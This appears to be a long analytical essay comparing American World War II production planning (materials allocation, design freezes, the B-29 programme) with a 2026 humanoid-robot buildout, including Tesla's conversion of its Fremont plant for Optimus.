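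The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) told manufacturers to list the metal that each product required, including what they would cut away as scrap. Suppose a company plans to build 300 tanks in a quarter, and each takes 40 tons of steel:

1. The company tells the War Department that it needs 12,000 tons.
2. The department adds this to the needs of its other programmes and sends the total to the Board.
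3. The Board compares the requests of all the agencies with the expected supply, and gives the department 85 percent of what it asked for.
4. The department decides what to cut. If it cuts everything equally, the tank maker gets 10,200 tons, enough for 255 tanks.
5. The tank maker passes 1,020 tons of this to the firm that makes its tracks, in the form of an allotment number that works like a ration ticket.
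6. The track maker writes the number on its order, and the steel mill ships the steel.

Firms that sold standard products to many kinds of customers did not fit into this chain, so they got their allotments from the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The 85 percent in the example is close to the actual figure for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943, according to data Landon-Lane and Rockoff took from the Board's records.

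| Carbon steel, October to December 1943 | Million short tons |
|---|---|
| Amount the agencies said they needed | 19.6 |
| Supply the Board expected | 15.4 |
| Amount the Board allotted to the agencies | 16.7 |
| Amount the agencies passed on to their main contractors | 15.9 |

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that this plan came too late to explain the success of American war production, which historians have often credited to it. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak, and growth did not speed up afterwards. They also note that agencies passed on less steel than they received. If steel had still been desperately short, the agencies would probably have found a use for all of it.

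Landon-Lane and Rockoff also find little sign that the plan increased output per ton of metal. Labour productivity in merchant shipyards rose by about 12 percent between the start of the compulsory plan and the peak of production, but they attribute most of this to long runs of the same ship. They see the plan as a retreat from central control, since it covered fewer materials than its predecessor and left more decisions to the military and its contractors.

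### The dispute over whether the programme was feasible

Supply and demand were closer to balance by 1943, partly because new mills had opened and partly because the government had cut its orders after a long dispute. In January 1942 Roosevelt had called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year. The Board calculated that everything the military wanted for 1942 added up to about $60 billion, but its staff thought the economy could produce only about $40 billion.

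The challenge came mainly from two economists at the Board, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), they based their analysis on national output and the labour force. In outline, the method estimates what a country can produce with its workers, subtracts what civilians need, and treats the remainder as the maximum available for war.

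Ordering too much can reduce output, because a tank that lacks one part is useless, however much steel has gone into it. *Full Tide of War* describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. In the summer and autumn of 1942, dozens of production lines closed briefly because they had run out of materials.

The Board's planning committee first warned about the military's total demands in March 1942. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the episode, names the warning's main opponents as General Somervell, who ran Army supply; Admiral Robinson, his Navy counterpart; and Patterson, the undersecretary of war. They argued, reasonably, that ambitious targets can push people to produce more, and the Board partly accepted this. In October Nathan reported that the programme for 1943, then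 $115 billion, was impossible. The military eventually cut its demands for that year to about $80 billion.

American industry exceeded the economists' estimate for 1942 by about 10 percent but still fell more than a quarter short of the original programme.

### Where command stayed weak

On paper the Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, had all the president's powers over industry. But he left the most important one, the power to sign military contracts, with the Army and Navy, because he thought that taking it over would slow production and that he could not recruit enough good people to do the buying. The military therefore controlled how much demand there was for materials, while the Board was responsible for making the supply meet that demand.

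Officials in charge of particular products made the Board's job harder. William Jeffers, the "rubber czar", demanded valves and other parts that the Navy and the makers of aviation fuel also needed. TIME reported that he got 43.6 percent of what he wanted. In February 1943 Nelson said he was "fighting for [his] life" against Army and Navy demands to abolish the Board, according to a newspaper report headed *Production in U.S.* That month he fired Eberstadt, whose plan had not yet taken effect.

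Some agencies also misled the Board. The office that allocated aluminium for aircraft at first overstated its needs to get more. When it received less than it requested, it did not make the production cuts the plan required.

The American war economy was therefore much less centralised than the Board's legal powers suggest. The order to stop making cars worked well partly because it was simple, so officials could easily see whether a factory was complying. It was harder for them to tell whether an aircraft programme needed all the aluminium it had requested.

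### Outbidding carmakers for factories and parts

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the best comparison for the mobilisation is the California gold rush, because the government offered good prices and firms rushed in. If they are right, a commercial robot buildout could succeed without government orders, provided robots were profitable enough. The car industry is a difficult case for their argument, because government money was available in 1941 and carmakers still preferred to make cars. But war contracts offered limited profits, and a robot maker could offer firms higher ones.

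Converting a car plant's floor space to humanoid production might be affordable. At the densities that Denain and Rivière use, a plant the size of Ford's in Louisville could make about 300,000 cars or 270,000 humanoids a year. If each car earns a profit of $2,000 (an assumed figure), an eight-month refit would lose $400 million in profit. At a profit of $3,000 per humanoid, the plant would then earn $210 million a year more than it did from cars and recover the lost profit in about two years, leaving aside the cost of new equipment. At $10,000 per humanoid, it would recover the lost profit in about ten weeks.

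The advantage could disappear as robots became cheap. At Todd's eventual price of $2,000, a humanoid could not bring in as much money as the car it displaced, unless factories made far more robots than cars in the same space. At that price, robot makers might have to build their own plants or use ones that carmakers had abandoned.

Outbidding other buyers for precision gearboxes would be less useful, because in the short run it would mostly take gearboxes away from them. Those buyers include makers of robotic arms, and some of the arms would have gone to factories that make robot parts. Higher prices would eventually attract more gearbox makers, but not within a few months.

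### Emergency powers in 2026

A state-backed robot buildout could use existing laws such as the US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of others, allocate materials and facilities, and pay firms to expand. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, thinks the Act seems meant to allow fairly heavy-handed control of the economy.

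Recent uses of the Defense Production Act have been much milder. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it for weapons production, where rocket motors and guidance systems were among the tightest constraints. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) describes a power to consult companies and arrange voluntary agreements with them. In October the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries. Two weeks later Trump invoked it again to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use it to subsidise favoured industries.

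Robot makers could plausibly get this kind of help. The government could fund grinding machines, or give a robot maker's gearbox order a priority rating, which would move it to the front of the queue if few other orders had the same rating. An order to stop making cars would go far beyond these recent examples. Carmakers would probably challenge it in court, and even during the Korean War the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

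An order to stop car production would also do less to relieve shortages today than it did in 1942. The steel and rubber that carmakers gave up then were what the war plants lacked. A halt today would free workers, floor space, batteries and the magnets in electric car motors, but few gearboxes accurate enough for robot joints. Many of these gearboxes come from factories in Japan and China, which an American president cannot command.

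China's government influences its robot industry mostly through targets, finance and support from local governments. In 2023 the industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan list "embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot) as an industry of the future. This approach attracts many firms but does not allocate scarce parts among them. Late in 2025 the state planning agency warned that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products.

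The Chinese state could go further. It owns several large carmakers, so it could direct them as a shareholder, and a 2010 law lets it assign production and requisition civilian property when national security is under threat. It also has less need to halt car production, because China's carmakers already have idle plants. Something like the wartime system is therefore most likely in China, though the government has so far encouraged robot makers rather than commanded their suppliers.

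### Whether AI could plan better than the Board

Some of the Board's failures support the argument that it did badly because it planned with paper forms, and that advanced AI would do much better. Locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and the officials in charge of tanks did not know it. In June 1942 manufacturers sent in as many as 130,000 applications a week for priority ratings. Eberstadt's plan took months to start partly because he struggled to find staff who understood materials control. An AI system that could read every form and trace every part might have made even the Production Requirements Plan workable.

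Other failures came from people who had a reason to mislead the planners. An AI system could catch some of these failures, for example by comparing a factory's aluminium deliveries with the number of aircraft it finished. It would have more trouble checking forecasts, such as how many spare engines a new bomber will need, because the people who know most about this are often the ones asking for the metal.

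The feasibility dispute is the best test of the reply, because the planners already had a good estimate of what industry could make. The programme for 1942 was 50 percent larger than that estimate, which was wrong by only about 10 percent. A perfect forecast would have removed only that 10 percent error. The planning committee issued its first warning in March, but the military was still defending its programmes in the autumn because the Board lacked power over the people who placed the orders.

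A robot company with an excellent AI planner would be in a weaker position than Nelson was. The planner might work out that a certain gearbox factory should supply humanoids instead of robotic arms, but the factory's owner could refuse. The planner can help when both sides would gain, for instance by finding an idle grinding machine that its owner would gladly rent out. If the owner would lose by agreeing, the company has to pay more or go without. An unauthorised buildout would have the same problem, since it would have no legal authority to compel owners.

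A government could give an AI planner's decisions the force of law, but it would have to set the planner's goals, such as how many cars or robotic arms the country should give up to build a million humanoids. In 1942 Nathan's committee asked for a body with the authority to weigh strategic, economic and social needs against one another, because the committee could not draw up a sensible schedule without agreed aims. An AI planner could show the consequences of each choice in more detail, but carmakers, generals and voters would still disagree about which consequences to accept.

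A production plan made by AI would be easiest to carry out inside a single company that made its own gearboxes, motors and robots, because its managers would not have to bargain with suppliers for each part. Few robot makers control that much of their supply chain, and a company that wanted to would first have to build gearbox plants or persuade the owners of existing ones to sell.

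## Designs settled before mass production

Any production plan, whether an AI system or a War Production Board draws it up, starts from a list of the product's parts. If engineers change the design, the list changes too, and some of the tools, jigs and half-finished parts become scrap. Manufacturers therefore want to freeze the design before they tool up for mass production.

### What a design change costs

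Suppose a robot maker can machine a metal bracket from a solid block for $60, or pay $100,000 for a mould and then cast each bracket for $10. The mould saves $50 a bracket, so it pays for itself after

100,000 / 50 = 2,000 brackets

A firm that builds 500 robots a year, each with one bracket, would lose money on a mould for it if the design changed every year. The firm does better to keep machining the bracket, even though machining is slower and needs more skilled people. Frequent redesigns also make it less worthwhile to train workers for one short task, since they have to learn another when the part changes.

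At 50,000 robots a year, the mould pays for itself in about two weeks, so a large manufacturer can afford to change the design often. But a new mould might take three months to make, however many robots the firm plans to build. At high volume, delay is therefore the main drawback of changing a design.

American aircraft makers had little experience with fixed designs. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, explains that before 1939 an order for 50 planes counted as large, and that the customer kept adjusting the design even for those. Carmakers, by contrast, could freeze a model for at least a year.

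When the government began asking for planes in the thousands, the manufacturers asked it to freeze its designs. The Air Corps hoped to build its expansion around a few proven models, but it couldn't because the planes had to fight in too many climates and kinds of combat.

### How mature the wartime products were

A common explanation for the speed of wartime production is that factories were copying products engineers already understood. *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, from The Army Air Forces in World War II, offers some support for this. Every type of plane the Army's air force flew in the war was in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, and getting a plane from idea to combat rarely took less than three years. But "under development" could refer to very different stages, as a comparison of five products shows.

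| Product | Most advanced example when factories prepared to make it |
|---|---|
| Liberty cargo ship | Similar British freighters, and a kind of steam engine that ships had used for decades |
| Merlin aircraft engine | British-made engines in front-line fighters |
| B-24 bomber | A prototype and some hand-fitted early aircraft |
| M4 Sherman tank | The M3 tank, which had only just entered production |
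| B-29 bomber | Blueprints and a wooden mock-up |

The Liberty ship had the most settled design. American yards adapted it from a British freighter and gave it a triple-expansion steam engine, in which the same steam pushes pistons in three stages at falling pressure. The engine was slow and old-fashioned, but it needed no precision reduction gears, which were scarce and which the Navy wanted for warships. The yards built about 2,700 of the ships using a new method, welding the hulls instead of riveting them. Some hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two, so even a familiar design could fail when yards built it in a new way.

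A settled design did not help the war effort if the factory began deliveries too late. Doerry and Koenig (2019), in *Industrial Mobilization in World War I*, describe the Hog Island shipyard in Philadelphia, which built 110 freighters to a standard design. The yard delivered its first ship in December 1918, a month after the war ended. They suggest that the United States prepare detailed ship designs in peacetime, build prototypes to find problems, and store the jigs.

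The Merlin engine was already proven in British fighters when the Air Corps arranged in 1940 for Packard, an American carmaker, to build it, so Packard did not have to find out whether the basic design worked. It still had to redraw the engine to suit American production methods, which the official history says it did extraordinarily quickly. According to The Conversation, engineers converted every specification by hand from British to American measures. Packard began production in 1941, and the engine kept changing, with its rated take-off power rising from 1,300 to 1,700 horsepower by 1945.

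### The B-24 and the block system

The B-24 bomber first flew in December 1939, so Ford knew it worked, but nobody had yet designed it for mass production. In a memoir reprinted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, compared the plane to a tailor-made suit. The original maker, Consolidated, assembled it outdoors in California on a steel fixture. The sun distorted the fixture so much that no two planes came out alike without further adjustment.

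Wanek reports that the first 372 modifications to the B-24 took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. In January 1943, Consolidated's own plant needed 24,800 hours of labour to build one B-24 airframe. The modifications took about as much labour as building 14 airframes, and Ford went on to build thousands of the bombers. If the modifications had also stopped all 30,000 people at Willow Run from working for a day and a half, the idle time would have exceeded the hours spent on the modifications.

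Ford avoided many such stoppages with the block system. It built aircraft in blocks, each a set number made to one design, and held design changes for the next block. Suppose a plant makes 200 bombers a month and needs three months to prepare tools for a new gun turret. If it stops and waits, it loses 600 bombers. If it keeps building with the old turret while the toolmakers work, it loses very little output, but those 600 bombers are out of date.

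From January 1942 the Army set up modification centres, mostly in airline maintenance shops, where mechanics added armour, guns, radios or extra fuel tanks to finished planes. *The Production Record* counts 28 centres during the war, with more than 45,000 workers at the peak. The Army's own repair depots did a further 40 to 50 percent of the work at the end of 1943. Until the summer of 1944, the Army thought output was too low to risk making more of the changes on the assembly line.

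Holding a design fixed also kept improvements out. By 1942 the Army thought the B-24 would be more stable with a single tail fin instead of two. Consolidated flew test models in 1943, and in April 1944 the Army decided that all future B-24s would have the new tail. Most of the planes built with it went to the Navy, and almost all the B-24s the Army used in the war had the old tail.

### From the M3 to the Sherman

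The design changes at Chrysler's tank factory were larger. Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, recalled that "the first design was scrapped before we could begin." The company then tooled up for the M3 and had barely started making it when the Army declared it obsolete and chose the M4 Sherman instead.

The M3's main gun was mounted in the side of the hull and could fire only within a limited arc. The Sherman moved the gun to a fully rotating turret but kept much of the M3's lower hull and running gear, so Chrysler could presumably keep using many of its tools. Building the M3 therefore gave the factory practice for the Sherman, and something to make while the Army settled on the tank it wanted.

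Carmakers were unusually good at this kind of change because they brought out new models every year. Wanek gives their experience much of the credit for avoiding long delays. However, tanks were harder to alter than cars. The M2A4, an early light tank, had 2,800 different parts and needed 2,000 blueprints, and a flaw in one critical part could disrupt the whole production line.

### The B-29, ordered before it had flown

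The B-29 is the closest wartime match to an immature robot, because the government committed factories to it before anyone knew whether it would fly. It was larger than any bomber then in service and had a pressurised cabin, remote-controlled gun turrets and a new engine. *The VLR Project*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, is the main source for the timing of the factory commitment.

| Date | Event |
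|---|---|
| September 1940 | The Army orders experimental models from Boeing |
| May 1941 | The Army authorises production |
| September 1942 | First flight, with over 1,600 aircraft on order |
| July 1943 | First production aircraft |
| June 1944 | First combat missions |

Production of the B-29 was authorised 16 months before its first flight. (The history's text puts the gap at six months, but the dates it lists are 16 months apart.) People in the programme called this "the three-billion-dollar gamble". General Arnold, who commanded the Army's air force, took the risk because he estimated that the Army's normal procedure of testing a plane before ordering it in quantity would delay delivery until at least 1945.

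The engine, the Wright R-3350, caused the most trouble. McCutcheon, in *Wright R-3350 "Cyclone 18"*, writes that Wright tried to do in two years what ordinarily took five. Before the B-29 order, the Air Corps had received only seven of these engines and had run them gently at low altitude. In the first four months of flight tests, 26 engines on four aircraft ran for a total of 365 hours. The first B-29 used 17 engines in about 25 hours of flying, or 99.5 engine-hours. Propellers ran out of control, gears failed, and exhausts caught fire.

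In February 1943 the second B-29 prototype caught fire and crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed the test pilot Edmund Allen, ten of Boeing's most experienced B-29 engineers, and about 20 people on the ground. Ortensie, in *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*, says investigators found that the engines were defective and Wright's quality control was unacceptable, but McCutcheon says they ultimately blamed the design of Boeing's fuel filler. The programme lost several months while engineers reduced the risk of fire.

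That investigation and later experience in service led to 48,500 engineering and tooling changes at the firms making the engine and its parts. Wright knew of some improvements that it could not make because other factories could not supply the parts. Forged cylinder heads would have cooled better than cast ones, but the country did not have enough forging capacity. Direct fuel injection would have reduced damage from backfires, but American firms could not at first make pumps to the necessary tolerances.

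Wanek writes that Ford had to handle 900 design changes to the B-29 after its first test flight, but this looks like a mistake. The official history says that Boeing, Bell and Martin built the plane, Fisher Body made airframe assemblies, and Wright and Chrysler made engines, and it does not mention Ford. There may have been 900 changes, but another company probably handled them.

### The modification crisis of early 1944

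By the start of 1944, Boeing was building B-29s faster than the Army could make them usable. Ortensie reports that only 16 of 97 finished aircraft were serviceable that January. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012) explains that workers fixed faults on the production line as they found them, but that the same fixes were difficult to apply at the other plants. Newly built planes flew straight to modification centres, which had too little hangar space and too few trained mechanics.

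The shortage of working planes also held up training. In late November 1943 there was one B-29 for every 12 crews, according to *The Twentieth Air Force* in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A month later, each crew had flown the plane for an average of 18 hours. The Army was testing and modifying the bomber while training people to use it, so a delay in any of these held up the others.

President Roosevelt had promised China that B-29s would be bombing Japan from Chinese bases by the spring. When Arnold visited Kansas on 9 March, he found none ready for combat. He gave the B-29 priority over every other Army aircraft and put General Bennett Meyers in charge. Boeing sent 600 workers, and suppliers got orders to put B-29 parts first. Mechanics resoldered thousands of electrical connections and replaced entire rudders. Most worked outdoors, often in cold so severe that they had to warm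 up every 20 minutes. By 15 April, 150 aircraft were ready.

The B-29 entered combat before its engine problems were fixed. Ortensie cites a safety report that traced 14 of the 29 B-29 crashes up to May 1944 directly to the engines and their systems. The bombers flew their first mission on 5 June, against Bangkok, and attacked Japan ten days later. According to NASA, a B-29 arrived at the government's aircraft engine laboratory in Cleveland only on 22 June, so that researchers could test their remedies for overheating. Arrighi, of NASA's Glenn Research Center, reports that two of the changes improved performance by 38 percent when the engines needed the most cooling.

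The B-29 eventually became dependable. At first its engines could run for only about 100 hours between overhauls, but by the end of the war they could run for 400. The labour needed to build each plane fell from more than 150,000 hours to 20,000. By the end of August 1945 the Army had accepted 3,763 B-29s.

Arnold estimated that the gamble saved at least half a year, but few commercial firms could absorb the consequences. The Army accepted planes that did not fly, paid to rebuild them, and sent crews up in aircraft it knew to be dangerous. A robot maker that delivered 97 machines, of which only 16 worked, would have to take the rest back and might not get another order.

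The crisis also shows that production figures can overstate usable output. A count of B-29s leaving the factory in January 1944 would have been six times the number the Army could use. Counts of robots shipped could mislead in the same way.

### Was a working example necessary?

Some designs that began without a working example did well, and others failed. The Army bought the B-25 bomber without an experimental prototype, and it became a favourite with pilots. The Army also ordered the B-26 without a prototype, and so many crashed that production stopped in 1942 until the maker had enlarged the wing. The Army ordered the B-32 in case the B-29 failed. The B-32 used the same engine and first flew two weeks earlier, but it had so many problems that the Army received only 118 of the nearly 2,000 it had ordered, and fifteen of those saw combat.

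So factories could mass-produce an unproven design, but nobody could predict when it would be usable, or whether it ever would be. The best single criterion for judging a planned ramp-up is whether a working example already does the job reliably. Such examples existed for the Liberty ship and the Merlin, so engineers mainly had to work out how to produce them in quantity. With the B-29, they also had to make the design work while four factories were building it.

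American tanks look like a counterexample. From 1920 to 1935 the Army built only 35 tanks, all with hand tools and to completely different designs, and in 1940 it had 28 ready for combat. By 1945 the country had made more than 88,000. This is good evidence that a country can mass-produce something it has hardly made before, if it has money, engineers and experience of mass production in other industries.

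But tanks already worked. Armies had used them since 1916, and German tanks had just helped to defeat France, so American engineers could see what a successful tank had to do. The equivalent today would be a country with no robot industry copying a capable robot from abroad, and it might well catch up within a few years. The tank record is not evidence that a country could start mass-producing just as quickly a robot that nobody has yet built.

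### Where humanoids fall

By this criterion, general-purpose humanoids are closer to the B-29 than to the Liberty ship, because no model yet does most of the manual work a person can do. Even the B-29 comparison may overstate how far along humanoids are. Boeing was extending a type of machine that already worked. The B-17 had been flying since 1935 and did much the same job over shorter distances. A humanoid for one narrow task, such as moving boxes in a warehouse, could meet the criterion much sooner. Its maker might use it to get a factory running before a better design arrived, as Chrysler did with the M3.

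One advantage robots have over bombers is that a maker can send new software to every machine it has sold. It could freeze the design of the body, build it in large numbers and keep improving the software. That works only if the hands and joints are good enough for the jobs that later software will give the robots, and the maker cannot be sure of that until some robot has done those jobs. If the hands prove too weak or too clumsy, the robots already built will need new ones.

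## Humanoid robots in production in 2026: hands, reliability and software

In 2026 Tesla converted part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to build a humanoid robot, Optimus, while its engineers were still redesigning the robot's hands. The plant is the most direct test so far of the claim that car factories could switch to making robots.

### Tesla's conversion of its Fremont plant

Elon Musk announced in late January 2026 that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X. The last cars left the line in early May. According to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті*, crews dismantled both assembly lines in 46 days, removing the conveyors, robotic arms and concrete pits.

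Tesla therefore kept the floor space but little of the car tooling. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that the company also moved workers and engineers from the closed lines to the robot programme, and dozens more from the Model Y. No official ordered Tesla to stop making the two cars, which supports the view that expected profits can sometimes replace a government order. But Tesla kept making the Model 3 and Model Y, which account for most of its sales.

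In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla says construction of the robot line began after the car lines were removed. On 21 October the company announced that production had started, about five and a half months after the last cars were built. That is slightly faster than the six to ten months Denain and Rivière allow for refitting an American car plant.

Starting production is easier than reaching full output. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but that Musk expects reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer". If he is right, the whole conversion will take at least 17 months. The Detroit Tank Arsenal also took longer to reach full operation than it took to build.

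Tesla wants a second line in Texas to make ten million robots a year. Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarises a July investor call in which Tesla described its construction projects as one of the largest expansions of American capacity since the Second World War. The company said it would accept slightly lower efficiency to finish sooner. Golberg's *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer* (2026) reports that Musk, in the same month, called Optimus the hardest product to industrialise in Tesla's history, partly because it needs an entirely new supply chain.

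### Targets and actual output

The most detailed account of Tesla's output is The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, published in September 2026. It reports that production rose roughly tenfold, from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Tesla had not yet announced production on the new line, so some of the robots presumably came from a smaller pilot line.

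| When Tesla or Musk set the target | Target | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One to two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed; a few dozen a week in spring 2026 |
| Reported September 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| October 2026 | About 20,000 a week after a year or longer | No figure published |

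The two older targets come from *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). Musk's record is a reason to discount his dates, but the tenfold increase shows that Tesla can now build many more robots.

If "several hundred" means 400, Tesla was making robots at about 2 percent of the line's designed rate. Reaching 20,000 a week by October 2027 would require a 50-fold increase in 14 months, or almost 30-fold a year. American tank output grew twelvefold in its best wartime year, also from a small base. Making a million robots a year would also require about twice the world's current output of some precision gearboxes.

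Tesla's financial reports don't show how many robots it makes. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the robot lines in California and Texas as under construction and gave no capacity for them. Tesla also warned in the update that production rates depend on equipment uptime, component supply and other factors, so even a stated capacity would not show how many robots it made. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that the third-quarter report gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and still left its capacity blank.

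At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus to be built at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk gave the same date in October and did not say how many robots he meant.

Most of the robots built so far do no productive work. According to Lambert, Tesla uses them mainly for testing, training and collecting data. The few in its factories do specific programmed tasks in closely supervised areas. Tesla does not plan to sell the current version, because the commercial one has to meet stricter durability standards.

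### Why one change leads to others

A humanoid combines actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints), sensors, a battery, a computer and control software. In many new designs the software is a neural network that has learned from examples. It controls the robot in a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. Cameras, joint sensors and any touch sensors measure the positions of the limbs and the object.
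2. The network uses these readings to calculate where each joint should go next.
3. Motor controllers feed current from the battery to the actuators.
4. The joints move, and the sensors take new readings.

What the network has learned applies to a particular body. Suppose engineers fit stronger fingers that are five millimetres longer, have new touch sensors and add 300 grams to each hand. With the arm stretched out, the hand is about 70 centimetres from the shoulder, so the shoulder has to resist an extra

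0.3 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.7 m ≈ 2 newton-metres

If the shoulder motor was already close to overheating, the robot needs a bigger one, which may drain the battery faster. The new sensors need cables through the wrist, where there is little room. Technicians have to calibrate each hand so that a given reading means the same force on every robot. The old network will misjudge where the fingertips are, and none of its training data includes readings from the new sensors. The maker therefore has to record new examples, retrain the network and repeat the durability tests.

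Many changes are less disruptive than this. A new cover might affect nothing else, and engineers can train a network on many simulated hands so that it works despite small differences between them. But the hand touches almost everything the robot works on, so changes to it are among the most likely to require new training.

Tanks and bombers also depended on parts working together, which went badly wrong in the B-29's engines. But their crews supplied the intelligence. When the Army replaced the M3 tank with the Sherman, gunners had to learn a new turret, but they already had working hands, eyesight and common sense. Crews could also compensate for small faults, as a driver does when a clutch starts to slip. A humanoid's maker has to build that ability into the robot.

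The robot maker has one advantage, because it can copy one trained network to every robot with the same body, whereas the Army had to train every crew.

Tesla's schedule for Optimus shows how these dependencies could cause delays. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company is still working on the hand and the structure of the AI. It also plans to install a new computer chip around April 2027. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that the chip has about ten times the computing power of the current one.

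Tesla's cars record data as customers drive them, but the company has no comparable fleet of humanoids, so it needs robots to produce training data. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". The software starts with data from people, then improves through trial and error in simulation and on real robots.

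At 400 robots a week, building enough for the academy would take roughly six months to a year. If Tesla redesigned the hand during that time, some of the practice would be on a hand it no longer made. Most of the early robots would also be used for training. Similarly, training planes made up nearly half of American aircraft deliveries in 1941.

### Hands and the sense of touch

According to 易, Tesla's engineers have nearly settled most of the robot's electromechanical design, but not the hand. On the October call, one of them said the hand's custom gears still had reliability problems. Musk said fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. The September reports also described hands breaking, misaligned parts on the assembly line, and suppliers who couldn't maintain quality as volumes grew.

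In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee says dancing looks hard but is fairly easy for a robot, because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, since the robot has to apply the right force. He suspects that human hands may always be better at some tasks because living tissue repairs itself.

In that debate, Clara Collier summarises a more specific objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argues that human touch is so complex that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals behind manual skill, and so can't collect the training data a robot would need. A video of someone plugging in a cable shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or the small slip that makes them tighten their grip. Even thousands of hours of such video might not supply this information.

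Collier also gives the common reply that robots can use different sensors from people. Self-driving cars' cameras aren't as good as human eyes, but many cars make up for this with radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser light. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure and infrared sensors. A robot therefore needn't copy human skin, but the reply doesn't establish which combination of sensors would be good enough, and somebody would still have to collect data with them.

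Tangermann reports that Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that fits over the robot's hand, instead of building touch sensors into the hand itself. Workers can replace the glove quickly, which would make repairs cheaper. The glove's development also means that the robot's touch system was still changing months after Tesla had dismantled the car lines.

Brooks's argument is strongest for work such as fitting flexible cables or sorting soft goods. It matters less for lifting a plastic crate, because a gripper can squeeze the crate harder than necessary without damaging it.

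### Hours between failures

In October, Musk said that one of Tesla's remaining problems was making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Todd's cost estimate assumes that a humanoid lasts three years.

The table shows how much wear could add to the cost of an hour's work if the robot works 20 hours a day. The prices are illustrative, and the costs exclude repair labour.

| What wears out | Price | Lifetime | Cost per hour of work |
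|---|---|---|---|
| Whole robot | $20,000 | One month | $33 |
| Whole robot | $20,000 | One year | $2.70 |
| Pair of hands | $4,000 | One month | $6.70 |
| Replaceable gloves | $200 | One week | $1.40 |

A robot that lasts a month would cost more than many workers, but one that lasts a year could be a bargain, even though nobody would buy a car that lasted only a year. A cheap glove that takes most of the wear makes economic sense even if workers have to change it every week.

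Complexity makes breakdowns more frequent. If a robot has n actuators, and each runs for an average of T hours before it fails at random, the average time until the first failure is

T / n

A robot with 50 actuators that each last 10,000 hours on average will have one fail about every 200 hours, or every ten days if it runs 20 hours a day. To run for 2,000 hours between failures, its actuators would each have to last 100,000 hours. Adding joints to a hand can therefore make the robot less reliable, even if the hand can do more.

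Software errors can stop work too. A robot that performs 60 operations an hour and succeeds at 99 percent of them will fail about once every 100 minutes. At 99.99 percent, it will fail about once a week if it works 24 hours a day. Lee compares this to Waymo's driverless cars, which he says could handle 99 percent of cases a decade ago. Nobody could predict how long the remaining improvement would take.

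Lee gives another example, Starship, which makes small robots that deliver goods along pavements. Six years ago he thought they were about to spread everywhere because they worked well. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. He isn't sure why, but suspects a combination of low profit margins and the cost of repairs and human help. A humanoid with many more joints could face the same problem even after it had learned its job.

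Battery life is easier to manage. Lee imagines a prototype that runs for only an hour or two. If a robot worked for two hours and charged for one, a factory would need three robots to keep two workstations running. The factory could also swap batteries or plug in robots that stay in one place. These remedies are harder to use on building sites or in homes.

### Results from other factories

The American company Figure tested its humanoid robots for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. In November 2025 it reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time. At three parts per load, that is about one load every 150 seconds, compared with Figure's target of 84 seconds. Some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the production line. Figure found that the forearm failed more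 often than any other part, because it has many moving parts and cables in a small space.

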